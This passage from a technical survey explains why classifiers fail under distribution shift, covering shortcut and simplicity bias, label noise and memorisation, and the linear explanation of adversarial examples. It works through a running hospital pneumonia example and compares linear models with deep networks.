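| Best for the training data | 95.0% | 63.5% | 0 |
| Both features equally influential | 94.6% | 50.0% | 0.35 |

An ordinary test would hardly distinguish the last two, which are 0.4 points apart before the reversal and 13.5 points apart after it.

Hermann and colleagues generated datasets with 3,200 training examples and two features. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time, the shortcut predicted it at most as often, and the two had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. Each input was the sum of the two features, each placed along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers then amplified the shortcut's part of the input by up to 64 times relative to the core feature's. This made the shortcut easier for a network to pick up, or more "available", without changing how well it predicted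 the label.

Models with only linear units showed little shortcut bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a bias. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even though the core feature predicted the label better.

Amplifying a feature need not affect a linear model, because if the feature becomes 64 times larger, a weight 64 times smaller gives the same predictions. The two classes overlap in these data, so the logistic loss has a minimum, and training that converges produces the same classifier at any scale.

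The linear model that Puli and colleagues trained had a strong bias because neither condition held. The classes in its training data were perfectly separable, so training favoured classifiers that need only small weights, which made scale matter. The model also had 298 noise columns it could use to memorise the exceptions, while the inputs in the other experiment contained only the two features. Linear models can therefore have shortcut bias, but Hermann and colleagues found that non-linear units add a bias on data where linear units have almost none.

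They support this with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks, using the neural tangent kernel to treat each network as a linear model with fixed features. With linear units, a small change in the scale of either feature has the same effect on the learned function. With ReLU units, the function is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and μ. In the hospital's data, that would be the spurious feature if its scale were more than 24% larger than the core feature's. The proof assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler one, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Still, because the kernel's features never change, the result shows that features that are non-linear in the inputs are enough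 to produce a shortcut bias, even if the network doesn't learn them.

The bias also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the circle's colour was the spurious feature and the square's was the core feature. When the circle was larger, the network relied on its colour more than it should have, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. On Waterbirds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds.

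At first sight, Lim and colleagues contradict the finding about linear models, because they derive shortcut reliance in linear networks. In their data, the examples that fit the shortcut form large clusters and the exceptions form small ones. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to each other, the linear function with the lowest squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

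π_k m / (v + π_k m²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that two large clusters each contain 45% of patients, two small ones each contain 5%, and m is 1:

| Variance within clusters | Weight for a large cluster | Weight for a small cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
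| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

When there is no spread within clusters, a cluster's size doesn't affect its weight. With a variance of 0.25, the large clusters get nearly four times as much weight as the small ones. The spread acts like a ridge penalty because larger weights increase the error it causes, and a direction that helps only 5% of patients doesn't reduce error enough to justify a large weight. Lim and colleagues therefore object to theories that assume almost no variation within clusters, including the theorem of Hermann and colleagues.

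The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues calculate the weights of the linear function that best fits the training distribution, so they measure total reliance on the shortcut. Shortcut bias measures only how much a model's reliance exceeds the best classifier's. If the best classifier is linear, a linear model that matches it has a shortcut bias of zero however heavily it relies on the shortcut, and the hospital's regression is an example.

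Lim and colleagues also prove that a strong enough penalty on large scores makes logistic training settle on the same boundary as squared error, which still favours the large clusters. Maximising the margin is therefore only one cause of shortcut reliance. This result is consistent with the repair that Puli and colleagues proposed, because the core feature in their linear task equals the label exactly, so a classifier can give every example the same margin. A linear classifier generally can't do this when the examples within a cluster vary.

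To connect their theory to ordinary networks, Lim and colleagues tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They found that labels based on the shortcut were more closely aligned than the true labels with the patterns that the network's tangent kernel makes it learn fastest. However, they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's own predictions, so some alignment was likely from the start.

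### Simple features crowd out complex ones

A network can also ignore a feature because the feature is complex. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. By this measure, the hospital's temperature readings are more complex than its oxygen saturation readings, because both extremes of temperature mean illness, so temperature needs two thresholds while oxygen saturation needs only one.

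In one experiment, every example had 50 features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. For one feature, a single threshold separated the classes, while the values of the other 49 fell into five bands that alternated between the classes. The researchers tested trained networks by shuffling some of the features between examples. The networks still ranked the examples perfectly when all 49 banded features were shuffled, but did no better than chance when the simple feature was shuffled. The results were the same with 249 banded features.

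The networks ignored the banded features even when the simple one was less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature predict the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while the seven-band features still predicted it perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 94% to 95% on the test data, even though they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. A search over training settings didn't help.

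This may be because the networks had memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, which left few errors for the banded features to explain. Their training scores were between 98% and 100%.

Logistic regression would also score about 95% on these data and would misclassify mostly the same examples, because it too would depend on the simple feature. But the regression has only one weight for a banded feature and so can make almost no use of it, whereas the network can use such features but doesn't. Removing the simple feature therefore corrects the network's failure but leaves the regression with almost no usable information. In the hospital example, both models could ignore low temperatures, but only the network would improve if the hospital deleted the column for the portable machine.

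The effect also occurs with images. Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four modern image networks classified them by the digit alone, although one could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't use the digit.

Relying on simple features can help under other shifts. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay et al., 2023) studies covariate shift in models that predict by adding a simple function of some features to a complex function of others. The simple function needs less data to learn, so training estimates it more precisely, and errors grow less when its inputs shift than when the complex function's inputs do.

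Suppose that some combinations of features become 50 times as common, but no value of the complex features becomes more than twice as common. The model's error on the training distribution is 0.010, of which 0.001 comes from the simple part. The usual bound on the error after the shift is 50 × 0.010 = 0.50. The new bound is 2 × (50 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.010) = 0.14, provided that training has learned the simple part this precisely. In experiments on synthetic data, images and imitation of recorded behaviour, deep models also handled shifts in simpler features better than shifts in more complex ones.

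So a network that relies on the portable machine may do well even if the machine becomes more common, as long as it remains as good a sign of pneumonia as before. That reliance makes the network fail if the machine stops being a sign of pneumonia.

### Repairs in the last layer

Kirichenko retrained only the linear last layer on balanced data, which repaired much of the failure on four benchmarks. Two are image tasks already described. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the model judges whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of particular groups of people.

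| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its size in the training data, where the shortcut helps, so they fall when a model stops relying on it. The hospital's regression would likewise fall from 95% to 90% without its spurious feature.

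Kirichenko trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 95% of images. Their worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but they scored 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. When the background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The hidden layers had evidently learned to recognise the birds, though the networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which may account for much of this ability.

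Networks without pretraining gave similar results on images that stacked a handwritten digit (the shortcut) with a harder picture (the core feature). Some of these networks were wrong on every image in the worst group, yet a logistic regression on their hidden features often recovered the core feature with high accuracy. The regression was much less accurate when the core feature was a car or truck and the digit had matched the label in every training image. Shah and colleagues had tested this case, so in the most extreme form of simplicity bias, the hidden layers also contribute to the failure.

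The last layer also accounts for only part of image networks' tendency to classify by texture. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ResNet-50 chose the object matching the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chose either object. Retraining only the last layer on images without their normal textures raised this share to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

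These experiments show where a failure can be repaired, but they don't establish what caused it. The last layer may have relied on backgrounds because they helped on the training data, or because of the maximum-margin effect. The hidden layers may also have amplified the background relative to the bird. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, a tenfold difference in scale helped lead the model to the shortcut, and in a network, training determines the scale of the last layer's inputs. If the hidden layers did amplify the background, the last layer failed as any logistic regression would on the same features, and the hidden layers made that failure more likely.

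### Features that never predicted the label

Some networks may fail because of features that were unrelated to the label even in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, analyse two-layer ReLU networks on data with core features, which predict the label perfectly, and background features, which are independent of it. They prove that the networks learn the background features anyway and then fail when those features change. They also prove that linear networks don't do this in the same setting.

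The cause is that a ReLU unit often responds mainly to one class. Suppose the brightness of the hospital's X-rays averages 0.5 in ill and healthy patients alike. At the start of training, the model gives everyone a probability of ½, so p − y is −½ for ill patients and ½ for healthy ones. If a hidden unit responds to every patient, as a linear unit does, brightness contributes

½ × (−½) × 0.5 + ½ × ½ × 0.5 = 0

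to the gradient of its weights, so the weight on brightness doesn't change. If the unit responds only to ill patients, the second term disappears and −0.125 remains. Each such step then changes the weight on brightness, although brightness says nothing about illness.

Here is a small network in which this has happened, with c for the core feature and b for brightness:

score = max(0, c + b) − max(0, −c + b)

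For an ill patient with c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the two units give 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.6 and the diagnosis is correct. If a new machine produces darker images and b falls to −0.5, both units give zero, and the score no longer distinguishes this patient from a healthy one. Without the ReLUs, the score would be (c + b) − (−c + b) = 2c, which doesn't depend on brightness.

Of the failures in this section, this one is the most likely to be specific to non-linear models. The data are already balanced, which is the usual remedy for a spurious correlation, and a logistic regression with enough data would give brightness a weight close to zero.

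It is less clear how much contamination contributes to failures on real images. Zhang and colleagues took robust encoders, such as CLIP's, and trained new networks of the same design to reproduce their outputs on in-distribution images. They fitted linear classifiers to the original and copied features. In-distribution accuracy was similar, but on shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. The copies did even worse on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, which contains images in different styles.

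The researchers argue that spurious correlations can't explain this, because any that affect the original features should affect the copied ones equally. This is partly persuasive, but the copies learned only from in-distribution images, and many different networks could match the originals on those images and differ on others. Contamination could cause that difference, but so could the lack of coverage that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe for logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues do report further evidence from deep networks that links the gap to contamination. The most direct test would be to remove the non-linear units and see whether the failure goes away, but a network without them could hardly reproduce CLIP's features.

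## Wrong labels in the training data

Wrong labels change the probabilities in the training data, which affects any model that learns those probabilities, whether linear or deep. A model with enough free weights can also memorise individual wrong labels.

### What noise does to the target

Suppose a patient has a true probability p of having pneumonia. If the hospital's staff record a share a of ill patients as healthy and a share b of healthy patients as ill, the probability that this patient's record says "pneumonia" is

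p̃ = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

With 20% symmetric noise, a and b are both 0.2, and a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. Every probability moves 40% closer to 0.5 without crossing it, so a model that learns the noisy probabilities exactly still gives everyone the right diagnosis. However, differences between patients shrink to 0.6 of their true size, so detecting them as reliably takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many records.

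Asymmetric noise can change the model's decision. If trainees miss 40% of pneumonias but never diagnose pneumonia in a patient without it, a patient with a 70% chance of pneumonia has only a 42% chance of being labeled with it. A model that has learned the labels perfectly will call this patient healthy, along with every other patient whose true probability is between 50% and 83%. Logistic regression, boosted trees and a deep network would all make this error if they fitted the data well. With more records of the same kind, they would only learn the wrong probabilities more precisely.

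The remedy is to find out how often staff make each mistake. If the hospital knows a and b, it can lower its threshold for a diagnosis from 0.5 to (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.3 here. It can also build the error rates into the training loss, but this doesn't always help. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) lists results for ResNet-34 with 40% asymmetric noise. A method of this kind raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 42.7% to 34.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A table of error rates for 100 classes has 10,000 entries, so errors in the table may explain the drop.

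### True labels first, wrong labels later

Deep networks trained on noisy labels tend to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do this too.

In the theorem, ill and healthy patients form two round Gaussian clouds with centres at v and −v. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the ratio of features to examples, d/n, has to be between 1 − ρ and 1. For a hospital with 500 patients and 20% wrong labels, that means between 400 and 500 features.

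During training, each patient's label pulls on the weights with strength |pᵢ − yᵢ|, the model's current error on that label. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are mislabelled. At the start, the model gives everyone a probability of about 0.5, so each label pulls with a strength of 0.5. Along the direction v, which separates the two groups, the correct labels pull one way with a total strength of 30 and the wrong labels pull the other way with 20, so the model moves towards the correct classification.

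As the model improves, the correct labels pull less on its weights and the wrong ones pull more. Once the model gives every patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.6, the 60 correct labels together pull with a strength of 24, and the 40 wrong ones pull equally hard in the opposite direction. With only a few features, training more or less stops there. With hundreds of features, each record also has a nearly unique pattern of measurements, and hardly any other record pulls on the weights along that pattern. A wrong label can then keep changing the weights until the model reproduces it.

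The theorem holds for large datasets if the clouds are narrow enough. The model gives the true diagnosis for half of the mislabelled training examples at the start and for more than 99.99% of them by the end of the early phase. With unlimited training, it eventually fits every wrong label.

Whether a linear model can memorise its labels is a matter of counting. If its boundary passes through zero, it can label n points in general position in

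2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

different ways, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With 500 patients and 10 columns, this comes to about 10¹⁹ of the 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible labellings, so the model has practically no chance of fitting random mistakes. With 450 columns and 20% wrong labels, the bound in the proof puts the chance that it can't fit them all below one in ten million.

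Liu and colleagues trained a linear model on 50 synthetic examples with 100 features, and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped in each dataset. Both models first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled examples and later memorised the wrong labels. The linear run is outside the range of the theorem because it had twice as many features as examples, but the extra features only make memorising easier.

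As in a linear model, a wrong label enters a network's gradient only through the error pᵢ − yᵢ. The theorem doesn't cover networks, because the factors that multiply this error change during training, whereas in a linear model they are the fixed inputs. However, measurements of pᵢ − yᵢ showed that correct labels dominated early in training and wrong ones later in both models.

The same repair also worked for both. For each training example, Liu and colleagues keep a running average t of the model's past predictions and add a term to the loss:

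(λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ·tᵢ)

This term lowers the loss when the model's predictions match its earlier ones, which it made before it had memorised much. Suppose the model now gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 0.8, and the running average of its earlier predictions is 0.9. Without the extra term, a correct label would pull with a strength of 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.8. With the term weighted at λ = 1.6, these strengths become about 0.99 and 0.01.

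The linear model stopped memorising wrong labels when they added this term, and so did the network. The network's test accuracy also improved at every level of symmetric noise:

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, extra term | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, extra term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
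| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

A narrow change based on an analysis of the linear model had the predicted effect on the network, which is good evidence of a shared cause. The change worked less well on real labeling mistakes. On Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. Real mistakes are often systematic, for example when a shop always lists one kind of jacket as another, and a model may learn them early, along with the correct labels.

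### When memorising does little harm

The ratio of features to examples also determines how much the noise increases the error. Suppose an ordinary least-squares regression is fitted to 500 patients, with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance and outcome noise of variance v. Without a shift, the formula from Tripuraneni and colleagues gives an added error of v · d/(499 − d) if d is below 499. If d is above 501, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly have an added error of v · 500/(d − 501).

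| Columns | Fits every outcome exactly? | Added error, in multiples of v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | no | 0.02 |
| 250 | no | 1.0 |
| 450 | no | 9.2 |
| 510 | yes | 56 |
| 2,000 | yes | 0.33 |
| 50,000 | yes | 0.01 |

Every model in the table is linear, yet the damage varies by a factor of several thousand. It is worst when a model has only just enough weights to fit everything, because those weights have to be very large. The model with 50,000 columns memorises outcomes using many tiny weights. Their effects mostly cancel out on other patients' records, much like those of the noise weights in the experiment by Puli and colleagues.

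The table doesn't show that if all 50,000 columns vary equally, the model also spreads the real relationship too thinly and learns almost none of it. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) worked out when a model can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. Roughly, the real relationship has to lie in a few directions in which the data vary a lot, and there have to be far more directions with little variation than training examples, so that those directions can absorb the noise.

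Few models meet these conditions exactly. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify interpolating models by what happens to their error as the dataset grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible error, tempered if it settles somewhat above that, and catastrophic if the model ends up useless. For example, copying the label of the most similar past patient is a tempered method. If the true diagnosis is always clear from the record and 20% of labels are wrong, this method will be wrong about 20% of the time, however many past patients there are.

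In this taxonomy, deep networks that interpolate noisy labels are typically tempered, and so are some kernel machines, which are linear in fixed features. The ResNet-34 results look tempered too. With 40% noise, ordinary training gave an error rate of 18%, far below the share of wrong labels but well above the 11% the same network reached with the extra term. So depth doesn't determine whether memorised labels do harm, and they can harm linear models more or less than networks.

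### Failing without memorising

A simple linear model can also fail under symmetric label noise, even if it can't memorise the wrong labels. The noise doesn't change the best decision for each patient, but the model may not learn it.

Linear discriminant analysis fits a Gaussian cloud to each class, assumes that both clouds have the same shape, and places a straight boundary between them. *Classification with Imperfect Training Labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2020) shows that under label noise this method generally doesn't approach the best classifier as the training set grows, unless the classes are equally common. Under suitable conditions, nearest neighbours and support vector machines do approach it.

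Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a blood value averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best rule is to diagnose pneumonia when the value is above 1.10. If staff then flip 20% of the labels at random, most of the patients labelled "ill" are really healthy. With unlimited data, discriminant analysis would put the boundary at 1.76:

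| | Correct labels | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Ill patients detected | 46% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 92.0% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the model misses more than three-quarters of the pneumonia cases. If half of all patients were ill, the boundary would be at zero with or without the noise.

Logistic regression can fail much more badly. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) study boosting methods that combine simple classifiers by minimising a convex loss. For any such method and any level of random label noise, they construct a simple dataset that the method can learn from correct labels, but on which it does no better than random guessing once the noise is added. Logistic regression also minimises a convex loss, and a small version of their dataset is enough to make it fail.

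Suppose the hospital takes two measurements of each patient and has three types of ill patient. Each type has a healthy counterpart with the signs of both measurements reversed.

| Share of ill patients | First measurement | Second measurement | Score with 10% of labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 2.92 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The sign of the first measurement is enough to diagnose every patient correctly. With correct labels, logistic regression finds a boundary that does this, because it can increase its weights until even a value of 0.05 gives a clear score. With 10% of labels flipped, a very high score for the first type of patient raises the loss, since one in ten of them is labeled "healthy". The weight on the first measurement stays at 2.92, which is too small to help the other two types much. The model then puts a weight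 of 3.54 on the second measurement. This raises the second type's score but pushes the third type's score just below zero, so the model misdiagnoses half of all patients.

This model has only two weights, so it can't have memorised anything, and more records wouldn't help it. A decision tree or a small network could give each type of patient a probability of 0.9 and diagnose everyone correctly despite the wrong labels. The network could do this because of the same extra flexibility that lets it memorise wrong labels.

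### Pretrained models for tables

Some recent deep models for tables don't train on the hospital's labels at all. TabPFN is a transformer with about seven million parameters. Its developers trained it once, on about 130 million synthetic tables. When it receives the hospital's labelled records and a new patient's measurements, it outputs an approximation of

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

where D stands for the labelled records and π for a possible relationship between measurements and diagnosis. The prediction is thus an average over many possible relationships, weighted by how plausible each is given the records. If 80 of 100 nearly identical patients have the label "ill" and 20 have the label "healthy", a good approximation gives the next one a probability of about 0.8. The parameters stay fixed, so the model can't go through a phase of early learning followed by memorisation.

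*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the model of that name with classical statistical methods. The model was competitive with linear discriminant analysis even on data that met that method's assumptions. When label noise was substantial, it did better than local averaging methods, which predict from nearby training examples. TabPFN seems to avoid much of the trade-off between discriminant analysis, which learns quickly from clean data but can lose accuracy when labels are noisy, and nearest neighbours, which tolerates noise but usually needs more data.

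Another test of TabPFN used numerical outcomes with added noise, where the true relationship was linear and only some of 100 features mattered. The lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, is designed for such data. TabPFN tended to predict better than the lasso when at most ten features mattered, though by less when there was more noise. Two other sparse linear methods tended to beat TabPFN when very few features mattered and there was plenty of data with fairly little noise.

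Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that their pretrained model and a newer version of TabPFN are quite robust to added label noise compared with tree-based models. Tree-based models are not linear, so this comparison doesn't show whether a pretrained model tolerates label noise better than logistic regression does.

In another experiment, TabICLv2 received a table in which one class had a single training example and the other had up to 15,000. It still correctly classified 20 test points near the single example. This is useful if the example's label is right, but if it were wrong, the model would probably repeat the mistake for every similar case, since no other nearby examples would have the correct label.

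### Noise and a shift together

Models that are more accurate before a distribution shift are usually more accurate after it, but memorising wrong labels can reverse this relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in linear classifiers and reports the same pattern in neural networks.

A linear model can't fit a wrong label using core features, so to memorise it, the model has to put weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the diagnosis. On new patients from the same hospital, the contributions of these weights mostly cancel out, but they stop cancelling if a shift moves many nuisance features in directions that lower an ill patient's score.

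Suppose the model has m nuisance weights, each of size w, and that the shift moves each feature against the sign of its weight by γ on average, with an independent spread of σ. If a patient's score s is positive but less than mwγ, the theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − exp( −m(wγ − s/m)² / (2σ²w²) )

that the shift changes the diagnosis. With 200 weights of size 0.1, an average movement of 0.25 and a spread of 1, the score falls by 5 on average. A patient with a score of 3 then has at least a 63% chance of a wrong diagnosis, and the exact figure is 92% if the movements are Gaussian. With only 50 such weights, the score would fall by 1.25 on average, and the chance would be less than 1%.

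More data can therefore make the model more fragile. Sanyal and colleagues simulated records with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, flipped 20% of the training labels, and fitted logistic regressions with a penalty on the size of the weights. As the training set grew, the models learned the useful feature better and their ID accuracy rose. But larger training sets also contained more wrong labels, so the models put larger weights on more nuisance features, and OOD accuracy fell. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose. A stronger penalty improved both ID and OOD accuracy, but at every strength the larger noisy datasets gave worse OOD accuracy than the smaller ones.

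The researchers chose the shift in this simulation after training and designed it to be as harmful as possible, moving each nuisance feature against the sign of the weight the model had learned. ID and OOD accuracy were still negatively related when they rotated the shift by up to about 45 degrees from this worst direction, but the relationship became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random shift in many dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees from the worst direction, so this result is compatible with the ordinary linear trend. For a linear model, wrong labels reverse the trend only if the shift lines up with the weights that memorised them.

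Sanyal and colleagues trained three-layer networks of different widths on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5 and the digit's colour is a spurious feature. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, then tested it on correctly labelled digits with a different link between colour and label. This shift wasn't designed against the model. When 15% of training labels were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but when 20% or 25% were wrong, they had lower OOD accuracy.

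They also fine-tuned about 400 pretrained image networks to recognise buildings and other sites in satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the type of site went with a particular region of the world. The OOD test used images from later years, much like the satellite data on which Miller and colleagues had found a nearly perfect line. The results depended on the noise and on how far training went:

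- With correct labels, networks that fitted every training example had positively related ID and OOD accuracies.
- With label noise at a rate of 50%, networks that fitted every training example had negatively related accuracies.
- With the same noise, networks that stopped short of fitting everything had positively related accuracies, though the relationship was weaker than with correct labels.

When Sanyal and colleagues removed the link between site and region but kept the noise, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. So the reversal needed wrong labels, interpolation and a spurious feature. They suggest that when a network relies on an easy spurious feature, most other features become nuisance features, which the network uses to memorise the wrong labels.

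Removing the noise restored the positive relationship in both kinds of model, which supports a common cause. But the researchers didn't measure what the networks relied on to memorise the labels, so the explanation is less certain for networks than for linear models. The noise level in the satellite experiment was also far higher than in most real datasets.

A hospital that adds thousands of cheaply labelled records could therefore make its model better on its own patients but worse on patients at another hospital. It can check for this by training separate models on a quarter, half and all of the records, then testing each on correctly labelled patients from both hospitals.

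## Perturbed inputs and inputs far from the training data

A tiny change to every input can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. For a linear model, the weights determine exactly how much more. If independent noise with a standard deviation of e reaches every feature, the score w·x + b typically moves by

e · √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

which is e times the Euclidean norm of w. If someone instead chooses the direction of each change so as to lower the score, it falls by

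e · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and each feature can change by at most e = 0.01. Random noise moves the score by about 0.01, while the worst change moves it by 1. If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, noise typically keeps that probability between 59.8% and 60.2%, but the worst change lowers it to 36%.

The worst change can move the score at most √d times as far as random noise does, where d is the number of features. That is 100 times for 10,000 features, but only about 3 times for a table with ten columns. A hospital that tests with random noise can therefore learn a fair amount about the worst case for its admission records, but very little about the worst case for its X-rays.

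### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that many small changes add up in a neural network just as they do in a linear model, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Early explanations had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

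"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that linear models also fail on perturbed inputs. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable to people, raised the error rate to 99%. On all ten digits, changes of this size gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deep network one of 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier.

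Goodfellow and colleagues found the harmful changes by treating the network as linear around each image. Their main evidence for the linear explanation is that this rough approximation worked so well. A control experiment also fits the explanation, since networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. One reason, from the norm calculation, is that random changes mostly cancel out in the score, so training on them does little to discourage many small weights that can add up.

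### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that extra features increase the score as well as the change that a perturbation makes to it. They enlarged the digit images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of features by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%, and it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel to make either one misclassify 99% of the digits.

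Whether more features make a model more fragile depends on what those features add. Suppose the hospital takes d independent measurements, which average μ in ill patients and −μ in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier is linear, with accuracy Φ(μ√d). For 95% accuracy, μ has to be 0.52 with ten measurements but only 0.016 with 10,000. Shifting every measurement by μ towards the other group's average moves an average patient to the decision boundary, so with 10,000 measurements, a shift of less than 2% of a standard deviation in each is enough. Any model with the best possible accuracy would have this weakness. Enlarging an image doesn't create this weakness, because the new pixels mostly repeat the information in the old ones.

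Linear models don't always have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin trained one on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. The trained model gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. The smallest change that moves an image to the model's decision boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

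The perturbations that fool a linear model on digits are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs can be invisible and look like random noise.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose the hospital measures lack of oxygen with two devices that almost always agree. The average of the two readings is 1.645 in ill patients and −1.645 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 0.01 and has nothing to do with illness. Here are two linear models:

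| Score | Accuracy | Sum of absolute weights | Change per reading that takes an average ill patient to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 95.0% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 20.5x₁ − 19.5x₂ | 94.7% | 40 | 0.04 |

The models are almost equally accurate, but the change needed to cause an error in the second is one-fortieth the size of the change needed in the first. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because real patients' readings almost never disagree enough to affect the predictions.

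Memorising training examples can tilt a model's boundary in this way. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. With a suitable penalty on its weights, the linear model's weight vector pointed within 3 degrees of the line between the two class averages. Without a penalty, the model fitted every training image, but its weight vector pointed 87 degrees away from that line and it was vulnerable to barely visible changes that looked like noise. So memorising exceptions can give a linear model the kind of adversarial examples that deep networks have.

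They suggest that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in networks, but they didn't test this. One of their results shows why a weight penalty might not protect a network. They rescaled the digit images to vary equally in every direction, then trained a well-regularised linear model that had a test error of 1.5%. Changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ still made it misclassify images, because the rescaling had magnified directions that contained almost no variation. A weight penalty limits fragility only if the weights act on the original inputs, and a network's last layer works on features that earlier layers have already rescaled.

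### Is a network straight enough?

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation more directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would be in the same region. They were in different regions, and the path from the image to its adversarial version crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

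That rules out the strict version, but the looser version can still hold, because a network's scores can be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if the slope changes little from one region to the next. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's scores along the direction of a harmful change, the scores rose and fell in long straight stretches, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. The slope at the original image is therefore often a good guide to which changes will do harm, even though the network isn't linear over the whole distance.

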